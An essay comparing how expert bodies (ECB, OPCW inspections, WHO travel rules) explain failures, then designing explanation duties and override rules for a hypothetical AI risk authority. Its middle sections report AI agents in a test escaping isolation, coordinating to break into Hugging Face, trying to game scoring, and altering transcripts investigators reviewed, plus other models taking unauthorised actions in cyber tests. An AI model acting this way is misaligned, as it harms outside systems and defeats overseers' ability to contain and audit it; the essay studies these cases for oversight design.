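In June 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU law, opened proceedings against Germany because German judges had refused to follow the Court of Justice (Euronews' *Brussels begins legal action against Germany over controversial ECB ruling* (2021)). The Commission was more worried about the precedent than about the bonds. The Court of Justice had said in 2020 that it alone can rule that an EU institution has broken EU law, since conflicting national rulings would endanger "the unity of the EU's legal order" (quoted in Agence Europe's *Eurogroup recalls independence of monetary institute*). If a French court ordered more bond purchases and a German court ordered fewer, the euro area would no longer have a single monetary policy.

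The Commission closed the case that December. According to the Commission's *December infringements package* (2021), Germany had affirmed that EU law takes precedence and accepted that only the Court of Justice can review the legality of what EU institutions do. The German government had also promised to use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent a repetition.

In *All's well that ends well?*, Giegerich (2021), a critic of the judgment, called this a complete disavowal of it by the German government. He also noted that the promise was weak because a government has few means of controlling an independent court. The Federal Constitutional Court did not withdraw its judgment and could reach a similar one again.

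### Stopping a chemical weapons inspection

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since April 1997. OPCW inspectors routinely visit sites that states have declared. Article IX also lets any member state that suspects a breach request a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not.

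States are supposed to try asking first. A state that receives a request for clarification from another has 10 days to send information that answers the doubt, and must explain how it does so. If the reply is inadequate, the doubting state can ask the OPCW's Executive Council, on which 41 member states sit, to obtain a better one. But it may also skip these steps and request an inspection at once. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets out what happens next:

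1. The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff. It must include the information behind its suspicion.
2. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and begins preparations.
3. The Executive Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the Convention.
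4. The Director-General notifies the state to be inspected at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country.
5. The inspectors report to all member states, and the Executive Council then considers whether there was a breach and whether the requesting state abused its right.

Stopping an inspection takes a three-quarter majority of all the Executive Council's members, or at least 31 of the 41. An absence or abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against stopping it, and the inspection goes ahead if at least 11 members do not vote to stop it. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected may vote. If both sit on the Council, stopping the inspection still takes 31 votes from the other 39 members, so it goes ahead if at least nine of them do not vote to stop it.

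The drafters could have required a majority to approve each inspection. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, does this by requiring at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to vote for an inspection. The table compares the Convention's rule with one requiring approval by a majority (21) of its council's 41 members. It assumes that neither state involved is on the council.

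| Votes to stop | Votes to proceed | Absent or abstaining | Under the Convention | If 21 had to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 41 | Goes ahead | No inspection |
| 15 | 20 | 6 | Goes ahead | No inspection |
| 20 | 21 | 0 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 30 | 11 | 0 | Goes ahead | No inspection |
| 31 | 10 | 0 | Stopped | No inspection |

To block an inspection under the Convention, a suspected state needs 31 governments to say openly, within 12 hours, that the request is frivolous, abusive or out of scope. If a request arrived at eight in the evening, the ambassadors in The Hague would have until eight the next morning to get instructions from their capitals and vote. If inspections required approval instead, the state could protect itself by persuading its friends to stay away from the vote.

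An approval rule would give better protection against harassment, since a state could use an inspection to spy on a rival's factories or military bases. The Convention instead lets the inspected state shield sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, and if the request was abusive, the Executive Council can consider making the requesting state bear some of the cost. These safeguards also slow inspections. The inspected state can bargain over access and need not let the team into the site until 108 hours after the team reaches the country, which is long enough to move a good deal of evidence.

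No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to test samples from the city, but did not request an inspection of a Russian site. The threat of inspection may have deterred cheating. Governments may also find it too risky to be the first to request one. A state that makes a request has to reveal some of what it knows, and may face a retaliatory request. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the evidence has gone, the suspected state will claim to be innocent. The 12-hour vote was meant to stop the Executive Council from protecting a suspect, but it has no effect unless a state makes a request.

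### Giving reasons under Article 43

With infectious disease, experts give advice, and states that do not follow it must explain why. The International Health Regulations of 2005 bind 196 states. When WHO's Director-General declares an international health emergency, he also recommends what states should do, for example about travel. *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective* notes that these recommendations are not binding.

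Article 43 applies to states that want to go further than WHO recommends. Their measures must not restrict international traffic, or intrude on people, more than reasonably available alternatives that would give the same protection. The measures must also rest on scientific principles and evidence, as *Managing borders during public health emergencies of international concern* explains. States must give WHO a health rationale for any measure that interferes significantly with traffic, which generally means refusing travellers or goods entry or exit, or delaying them for more than 24 hours. They must also inform WHO of such a measure within 48 hours of introducing it. WHO may ask a state to reconsider, and the state must review the measure within three months, but WHO cannot lift the measure or penalise the state.

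Some states ignored WHO's travel advice before COVID-19. During the West African Ebola outbreak, WHO recommended against general travel bans. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, searched government websites and news reports and wrote to embassies to find out what each state had done. Most of the 187 states for which they had clear information had kept to the advice, but 58 (31%) had not. Of these, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in an affected country and 15 imposed other substantial restrictions.

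That changed in 2020. On 30 January WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency, and its expert committee advised against any restriction on travel or trade. By then 60% of WHO's member states had already adopted some travel measure, according to *The adoption of international travel measures*. They had not necessarily all broken Article 43, because the most common measure at first was health screening, which usually interferes little with travel. Much tougher measures followed. *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic* cites a count of 174 countries, territories and areas with travel restrictions by 23 March. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* gives 96 countries with border measures on 3 April, so the two evidently did not count the same things. On either figure, many governments disregarded WHO's original advice.

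Many states did not give their reasons. In early February 2020 WHO knew of 72 states that were restricting travel, but only about a third had officially reported it. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* finds that governments kept imposing travel bans without offering a public health justification. Lawyers still disagree about whether the border closures themselves were illegal, since a government could argue that no milder measure would have worked against a new virus. The failure to report is harder to defend, because sending WHO a page of reasons takes little time, even in an emergency.

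WHO's first advice may also have been wrong for some countries. By late February it accepted that a state with few international connections might be justified in restricting travel early in an outbreak, to gain time to prepare. A rule forcing every state to follow the January advice would have prevented such restrictions. This is a good argument for letting states depart from expert advice when the evidence is thin, but it depends on their reporting what they did and why. Otherwise WHO learns less about which restrictions work, and other states cannot tell a careful decision from panic or prejudice.

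Unexplained bans also give states a reason to report outbreaks late or not at all. Under the bargain behind the Regulations, states report outbreaks promptly and other states avoid needless restrictions in return. In November 2021 South Africa reported the Omicron variant, and within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa.

Amendments to the Regulations took effect on 19 September 2025. Phelan and Gostin (2025) describe them as the most significant reform since the Regulations were adopted after the SARS outbreak, but the main changes concern fair access to medical products, finance and cooperation. They do not seem to have changed the basic rule in Article 43, which lets a state take measures other than those WHO recommends but requires it to explain them to WHO. The amendments also create a committee of member states to advise and assist in implementing the Regulations,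 but it cannot punish a state that fails to give an explanation.

### What happens when the parties disagree

| | European Central Bank | Challenge inspections | Health emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains to whom | The ECB to the European Parliament | A suspected state to the state that doubts it, and the inspectors to all member states | A state that restricts traffic to WHO |
| Who can stop the experts | All EU member states together, by changing the treaties | 31 of the 41 Executive Council members, within 12 hours | Each state, for its own borders |
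| What happens if the parties cannot agree | The ECB's decision stands | The inspection goes ahead | The state's measure stands |

The default favours the experts at the ECB and the OPCW, but it favours the individual state in a health emergency. This roughly matches the harm each mistake would do. An unnecessary inspection takes up a few days of officials' time, while a missed stock of nerve agent could kill thousands, so it makes sense to inspect when in doubt. An unnecessary border closure is expensive, but much of the cost falls on other countries, and voters will blame their own government if it keeps the border open and people die, so governments were never likely to give that decision to WHO.

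Defaults also determine how easily the rules themselves can change. An EU treaty change takes effect only if every member state ratifies it, whereas an amendment to the Health Regulations binds every state that does not object in time. A state can reject an amendment for itself, as the United States did in July 2025, but it cannot stop the amendment from binding the others. The Regulations are therefore much easier to amend than the ECB's mandate, but different states can end up with different rules.

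A default written into a treaty depends on states' willingness to follow it, because they control things the experts need. The ECB relies on national central banks to buy bonds, so the German judges could threaten a programme even though they had no power to stop it. WHO does not control border crossings. The OPCW's inspectors need the suspected state to let them in. A state that refused would be breaking the Convention, and the other members could suspend its rights or take the matter to the UN Security Council, but the inspectors could not force their way in.

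## A national AI risk authority that misses its target

No country has yet given an expert body a limit on AI risk to enforce, but the problem of explaining a failure has already come up. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The fullest outside account came from investigators whom OpenAI had let in. Like chemical weapons inspectors, most people who check advanced AI systems depend on others for access, in their case the companies that built the systems.

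### The bodies that exist in December 2026

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel may send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must state the facts and the reasons. The Commission may then investigate, but it does not have to. It must inform a board of member states' representatives before using its powers, and tell the board about any measures that follow. Article 90 does not require the Commission to publish reasons for doing nothing.

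Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and publishes results. It is part of a government department, so ministers can direct it, and it has no statutory power to stop a company from doing anything.

The nearest American equivalent is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly CAISI, in the Commerce Department. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points out that it had no mandate to collect incident reports or enforce rules. Federal policy relies on promises instead. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino,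 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

California and New York go further. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

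| Body | Limit on AI risk it could miss | What it must explain | Who can direct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | None | Its measures, to the board of member states | The Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Nothing by statute | Ministers |
| CAISSI | None | No known duty to explain incidents | The Commerce Secretary |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | None | An anonymised yearly summary of incidents, from 2027 | The governor |
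| New York's new office | None | A yearly report | The governor, through the head of the financial regulator |

California's law comes closest to setting a target, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. But it sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. Its duty to report a loss of control applies only if someone is killed or injured. The July break-in does not appear to have injured anyone, so a duty to report it would probably have depended on a separate clause about models that deceive their developers.

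### Bank-safety rules for AI companies

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators agreed on the Basel III rules, which make banks hold more capital when their business is riskier. Mehta proposes something similar for AI systems that companies use internally. Riskier systems would need larger safety "buffers", such as stricter isolation, more audits or slower deployment. Companies and outside researchers would also report dangerous findings to a government coordinator, which would pass them to expert groups with prepared response plans.

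The main measure of risk is a system's "effective compute-at-risk":

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used in training. A compares the system's autonomy with that of the most autonomous system in the industry, and R compares its reach with that of the most widely deployed one. Both A and R run from 0 to 1. A second measure counts the hours experts have spent attacking the system, weighted by their independence and access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 500 hours by a fully independent team count as 500 if the team can examine the model's internals, but as 100 if it can only send the model queries. A third measure scores how consistently the system behaves safely under pressure.

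The July break-in is a hard case for this formula. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, so anyone scoring them from the test's design would have given them a very low R. Mehta sets a minimum R for highly capable models and would have the coordinator recalculate when a system's reach changes. But in July the agents extended their own reach, and the people responsible could not have recalculated until they noticed.

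The scaling is also awkward for a body with a fixed limit. If a rival released a system twice as autonomous, an older system's A would fall by half, and so would its ECAR, even though the older system was no safer. Mehta wants the scale to move with the industry because companies can plan around a fixed threshold. That is a fair reason to use a moving scale for comparing companies, but a government also needs a fixed scale to tell whether risk has gone up.

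Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks is imperfect because AI capability has no balance sheet to audit, markets do not continuously reprice a laboratory's risk, and no lender of last resort can repair the damage afterwards. Regulators may also have only weeks to react. Mehta concedes that the ratios could give false assurance and wants them tested in exercises before anyone relies on them.

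The proposal mostly covers companies' duties to the coordinator, with less on the coordinator's duties to the public after its own failure. One feature is close to an explanation duty. When AI capabilities surge across the industry, the coordinator would have to explain its decision on the buffers publicly, but it would remain free to make that decision. Mehta also wants the system to lapse unless legislators periodically renew it.

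### Overseers who cannot judge

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that accountability works only if overseers can roughly follow what they oversee. He uses central banks as an example. A bank that explains its reasoning badly can still face hard questions from legislators or have its leaders removed, because legislators and their advisers understand enough to judge its performance. If the overseers understood far less than the body they oversaw, explanation, questioning and removal would all fail for that same reason.

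Suppose each of the three checks misses a serious failure 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time, but if they rely on the same assessment, and so make the same errors, that rises to 20%.

Rost's main case is an AI that governs people, but people would run an AI risk authority. Legislators could question its head much as MPs question the Governor of the Bank of England. The gap in understanding would be between the authority's staff and the AI systems. It would still affect everyone above the staff, since legislators cannot tell whether the authority judged well if the authority cannot tell whether a system is safe.

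There are early signs of this problem. When METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, investigated the break-in, it had over a thousand extremely long transcripts to review, so it had to leave much of the analysis to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents". The agents under investigation had also made small-scale alterations to about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. These findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the dangers of the company's own models and includes its model Claude's review of that assessment.

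Still, METR's three investigators reconstructed what had happened and why, mostly by reading the agents' written reasoning. The amount of material was a bigger obstacle than its difficulty.

Rost may also overestimate how much overseers' understanding matters. MPs have never been able to check the Bank of England's models, but they can see that inflation is 3.3%. An AI risk authority has no such figure, which would be a problem even if its overseers understood AI well. Its explanation duty should therefore start from events that people can recognise without knowing how an AI system works.

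### Triggers that outsiders can see

The design that follows is a construction from the precedents, and no government has proposed it. Suppose a legislature tells an AI risk authority to keep the chance of an AI system causing 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 10,000 a year. A long run of years without a disaster would say little about whether the authority was succeeding, so any of these events would oblige it to write an open letter:

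- A serious incident: an AI system injures someone, or enters an outside computer system without permission.
- Failed containment: a system that was supposed to be isolated gets access to the internet, or to other systems it should not be able to reach.
- A missed evaluation: the authority has not published its assessment of a new system by the date it had set.

The last trigger applies to an authority that avoids bad news by not looking for it. OpenAI would apparently accept a related rule. Its September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a certain kind of advanced training run.

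Nobody disputes that the agents got into Hugging Face. A trigger based on estimated danger would be more relevant but easier to dispute. Anthropic, for example, has an early-warning threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

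The authority would also need to avoid writing letters too often. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens of lesser incidents across the major AI companies. If the authority wrote a letter about each one, the letters would soon become as routine as the Bank of England's. It could instead list minor incidents every quarter and write a letter only when a trigger applies.

The authority would have to balance speed against detail. Even with help from OpenAI's staff, METR took 44 days from the end of the period it examined to publish its findings. The authority could publish a short notice within three days and the full letter within 45, then write again every three months until it had done what it promised.

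### A letter about the July break-in

The letter below follows the five British items. Its account of the agents comes from METR. The authority is invented, along with its powers, its forecasts, its earlier approval of the test and everything about other laboratories.

> 31 August 2026. Dear Minister, I am writing because AI agents entered a company's computers without permission in July. (1) *Causes and outlook.* OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had begun looking for ways to cheat after being accidentally given impossible tasks. We approved this test after reading OpenAI's description of how it would isolate the agents, but we should have tried to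 break the isolation ourselves. Three other laboratories rely on similar arrangements. If nothing changes, we think the chance of another break-in over the next 12 months is about one in four. (2) *Action.* We have suspended tests of this kind at all four laboratories. Each may restart once our staff have tried and failed to get out of its test environment and it has shown us that it can stop every agent within a minute. (3) *Horizon.* We expect all four to pass by 30 November. The chance of another break-in should then be below one in 50 a year. I will write again on that date, whatever the result. (4) *Trade-off.* These tests help companies repair software flaws before criminals find them, and we are delaying that work by three months. Suspending only OpenAI's tests would have let about three-quarters of that work continue, but left about a one in five chance of a break-in at the other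 laboratories over the next 12 months. (5) *Objectives.* You have asked us to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000. I cannot tell you whether we are doing so. Our last estimate assumed that isolation would hold, so I have withdrawn it. We will publish a new one by 31 January, after outside experts have checked it.

The authority would be most tempted to leave out that it never tested the isolation. A company can be at fault for an incident even if the authority did nothing wrong, so the minister needs to know which checks the authority made and which it skipped.

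The forecasts are judgements, and a single year would barely test them, because a one-in-four forecast of a break-in could be right even if none happened. But they give the minister something definite to disagree with, which Andrew Bailey's letters on inflation seldom did. After a few years of such letters, outsiders could also check whether events the authority had given a one-in-four chance happened about a quarter of the time.

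METR's investigation could not have supplied everything the letter needed, because its scope excluded OpenAI's remedies, earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI described its response separately in a post of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, under headings on securing its research environments, monitoring models' written reasoning and alignment research. An authority would need the legal power to examine both the failure and the remedies.

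### Secrecy, missing reports and shared blame

Companies have legitimate secrets, and details of an attack could help someone repeat it. In the July investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, and METR paraphrased others. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had withheld nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

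Anthropic redacted far more of another METR report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but the redactions leave the public unable to check the report's conclusions.

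An AI risk authority could write two versions of its letter. The minister and a small committee of legislators would get the full text. In the public version, the authority would state what kind of information it had removed and whether any conclusion depended on it, as METR does in its reports. Companies could ask for a redaction, but the authority would decide. It should not be able to redact its own mistakes, so the committee would need the power to publish any passage the authority had withheld without good reason.

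Some incidents will go unreported because nobody has found them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some. Collecting material for an outside check by METR led the company to the missing transcripts in August, before METR had read anything. They contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

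Other incidents will go unreported because reporting them is costly. A company that considers only fines will report an incident if

fine for a reported incident < d × fine for a hidden one

where d is the chance that someone discovers a hidden incident. If d is 20%, the fine for hiding an incident must be more than five times the fine for reporting it. California caps its penalties at $1 million per violation, which is very little for the largest developers, though they may care more about their reputations. A simple remedy is to charge nothing for a prompt report and a great deal for concealment.

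The authority would also be tempted to undercount serious incidents, because it would have to write an embarrassing letter about each one. An outside investigator or the victim of a break-in should therefore be able to require a letter too.

Sometimes the overseer helps cause the incident. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, as was then its normal practice, and that the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In Anthropic's own four cases, an outside firm built the tests, and a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet.

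In such cases, the authority's letter should separate what each party controlled. A senior executive at the developer would sign an annex about the model and its safeguards, and the head of the authority would answer for approvals, inspections and any tests the authority had run. If the authority had run the test that went wrong, someone outside the authority should investigate.

### What an outside check adds

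In October 2026, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training.

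The reason the risk is low matters more than the agreement that it is low. Risk kept low by safeguards may stay low as models improve, but if it is low because the model's abilities are limited, it could rise with the next model. An authority that accepted the company's conclusion without examining the reason might approve a more capable system because of safeguards that had never been the main reason the risk was low.

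The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. After seeing evidence left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. An AI risk authority's estimates would need a similar review, since a minister reading one would have no other way to learn that the reasoning doesn't fully support the conclusion.

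However, the review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, reviewers who need permission to publish may be cautious in ways readers cannot see. METR acknowledged a similar pressure in the OpenAI investigation. It knew that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its findings.

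Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared evaluators based inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that these evaluators lack the supervisors' power, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But the October review was useful despite this weakness, so the better remedy is to give such reviewers a legal right of access and public funding.

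### Tightening and loosening

Ministers could override the authority in either direction. They might think it too relaxed and order it to stop a training run it had allowed, or think it too strict and order it to allow one it had stopped. Section 19 of the Bank of England Act treats a rate rise and a rate cut alike. That makes sense because the Bank can reverse either, but wrongly allowing a training run and wrongly stopping one are not equally easy to reverse.

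Let p be the chance that a system is dangerous, H the harm it would do if it were, and D the cost of stopping a system that is harmless. If stopping it would prevent the harm, ministers should do so when

p × H > (1 − p) × D, or p > D / (D + H)

Suppose the harm from a dangerous AI system would be 1,000 times the cost of halting it for a week. A 0.1% chance of that harm is then enough to justify a one-week halt. A one-year halt costs about 52 times as much, so the chance would have to be about 5% to justify it. Ministers should therefore be able to stop a system quickly on slight evidence, but should need stronger evidence to keep it stopped.

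The same arithmetic makes loosening hard to justify. To overrule a one-week halt, ministers would have to be at least 99.9% sure that the system was safe, and they would be contradicting the people best placed to know. The numbers are invented, and a government that thought the possible harm was smaller would get a different answer. But the asymmetry remains as long as the harm is much greater than the loss from delay.

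| | Ordering a halt | Ordering that a halt end |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One minister, after consulting the authority if time allows | The cabinet, after consulting the authority |
| Reasons | A short statement within two days | A full statement, published with the authority's objections |
| Vote | A simple majority within 14 days, or the halt ends | Two-thirds, before the order takes effect |
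| Waiting time | None | 14 days after publication |
| Expiry | 28 days, renewable by another vote | Three months, with the same procedure for renewal |

A power to stop AI systems can also be abused. Mehta warns that a government could use safety powers to punish a company that has fallen out of favour or to force it to cooperate with intelligence services. A company's competitors might lobby for a halt. The early vote and short expiry limit the damage, and a court should be able to end a halt imposed for an improper purpose.

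Expiry protects the public less well when an override loosens restrictions. If a minister lets a company publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, other people will copy them and keep the copies after the order lapses. Overrides should therefore never permit an irreversible release. A government that wanted such a release would have to persuade the authority or pass a new law.

Ministers could also avoid the override by raising the limit, as a Chancellor can redefine price stability. Anthropic's August report includes updates to its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. To stop ministers from loosening the limit just after a near miss, the law could delay any looser limit by six months and apply it only to new systems.

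### Thirty-five seconds and 28 days

A section 19 order can run for 28 days without Parliament's approval and for three months with it. The first message on the main board the agents used to coordinate in July appeared on the evening of the 8th, over 50 agents had found it within a few hours, and the attack on Hugging Face began on the 11th. Activity on the board had dropped sharply by the end of the 13th, so a legislature with 28 days to vote would have been voting on something that had already happened.

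OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The 28 days are about 69,000 times as long. But the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. In July those steps would have mattered more than the speed of the stop, since a stop that took an hour would still have prevented the attack if someone had ordered it on the 10th.

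The authority would need rules for each step in stopping a suspicious run. The company's monitoring systems and duty staff would stop the run immediately, without waiting for permission. The authority would decide within a day whether to continue the halt, and ministers and legislators would intervene only if they disagreed with its decision. The authority should also test the stopping system without warning, because a company's own performance figures are weak evidence of how the system would work in an emergency.

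Restarting should always require prior approval. If a loosening override let ministers act first and seek approval later, as section 19 does, a company could finish a dangerous training run before the vote.

### Whether an override invites capture

The main objection to an override is that ministers would be most likely to use it under pressure from AI companies. These companies have money and expertise that ministers need, and they have a reason to lobby any minister who can overrule the authority. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) describes Washington's growing dependence on private firms to assess and control powerful AI. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice-president praised the preference for working with AI companies over regulating them when the White House announced the accord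 and order.

Anthropic's own lobbying is mixed evidence on whether AI companies seek weaker rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a draft bill that the company shared with Congress. Critics said the bill would displace parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block an AI system. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better. He also said the company had supported California's law when AI regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Companies do not always lobby for weaker rules, but a minister should not have to rely on their goodwill.

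A government that thinks it is in a race may override the authority without any lobbying. OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Ministers could say the same about their country. The two-thirds vote would not help much then, because the opposition might be just as afraid of falling behind. The main remaining protection would be the authority's published objections.

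Salib and Skinner, writing about central banks, reply that a government without an open override will apply pressure in private. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Such an arrangement gives Parliament or Congress nothing to vote on and gives the public no statement of reasons. This report is only limited support for an override, though, because CAISSI is part of the executive branch and has no power to stop a company, so the White House had no formal decision to overrule. A public override also wouldn't prevent private pressure, since a minister who expects to lose a vote has good reason to use private pressure instead.

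The case for letting ministers tighten the authority's decisions is much stronger than the case for letting them loosen them. A power to tighten lets ministers stop a danger the authority has missed, and if they abuse it, they waste a few weeks of work. Ministers have less need of a power to loosen, because they could already change the limit after a delay or ask the legislature for a new law. The best argument for it is that the authority might stop something urgently needed, such as AI systems defending hospitals against a cyberattack, and refuse to reconsider. If the law does include this power, the authority should also have to publish a record of every contact in which a minister, official or company asked it to change a decision. People would still try to avoid the record, but an official who left out a call would be breaking the law.

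## An AI risk authority answerable to treaty parties

A national AI risk authority could not stop a training run in another country. Governments that wanted a single authority to cover them all would have to create it by treaty. The treaty parties would then do the work of ministers by setting the limit on AI risk, reading the authority's explanations and deciding whether to overrule it. As of December 2026, no treaty body has binding power over AI risk. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI provides for a conference of its parties that can only discuss and recommend.

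### Where the talks stand

The United Nations has a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, while China and Russia voted in favour (Euronews, 2026). The members serve in a personal capacity. In a preliminary report released on 1 July 2026, they warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it (United Nations, 2026). Their first full report is due in 2027.

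*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This was probably wise for a new panel whose members come from rival countries. But it means the panel does only the forecasting half of a central bank's job. Governments have not set a limit for it to compare the risk with, and none of them has to reply to its findings.

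Governments discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. In consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments would therefore want something, such as access to chips, in return for accepting limits.

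The United States and China are also gathering supporters separately. In June, 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement favouring AI-driven growth. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will probably be based in Shanghai.

The United States and China have at least begun to talk. After a summit in Beijing in May, China announced a dialogue on AI, though CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the US government had not issued a similar statement. In September both governments confirmed the dialogue and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he also expected the two sides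 to compare methods for testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). They plan to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

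The incident channel is the nearest thing to an explanation duty between the two countries, but it has no published threshold for reporting. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If an American model broke into a Chinese company's computers, officials in Washington would have to decide on the spot whether the incident was serious enough to report.

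### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, expects artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Four of its researchers have drafted a treaty to prevent this: Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their main limit applies to the amount of computation used to train a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

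- Nobody may train a system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Training with less than 10²² FLOP needs no permission.

The upper limit is severe. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times more computation than the limit allows. To make the limit enforceable, the draft would also ban anyone from keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored site. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴.

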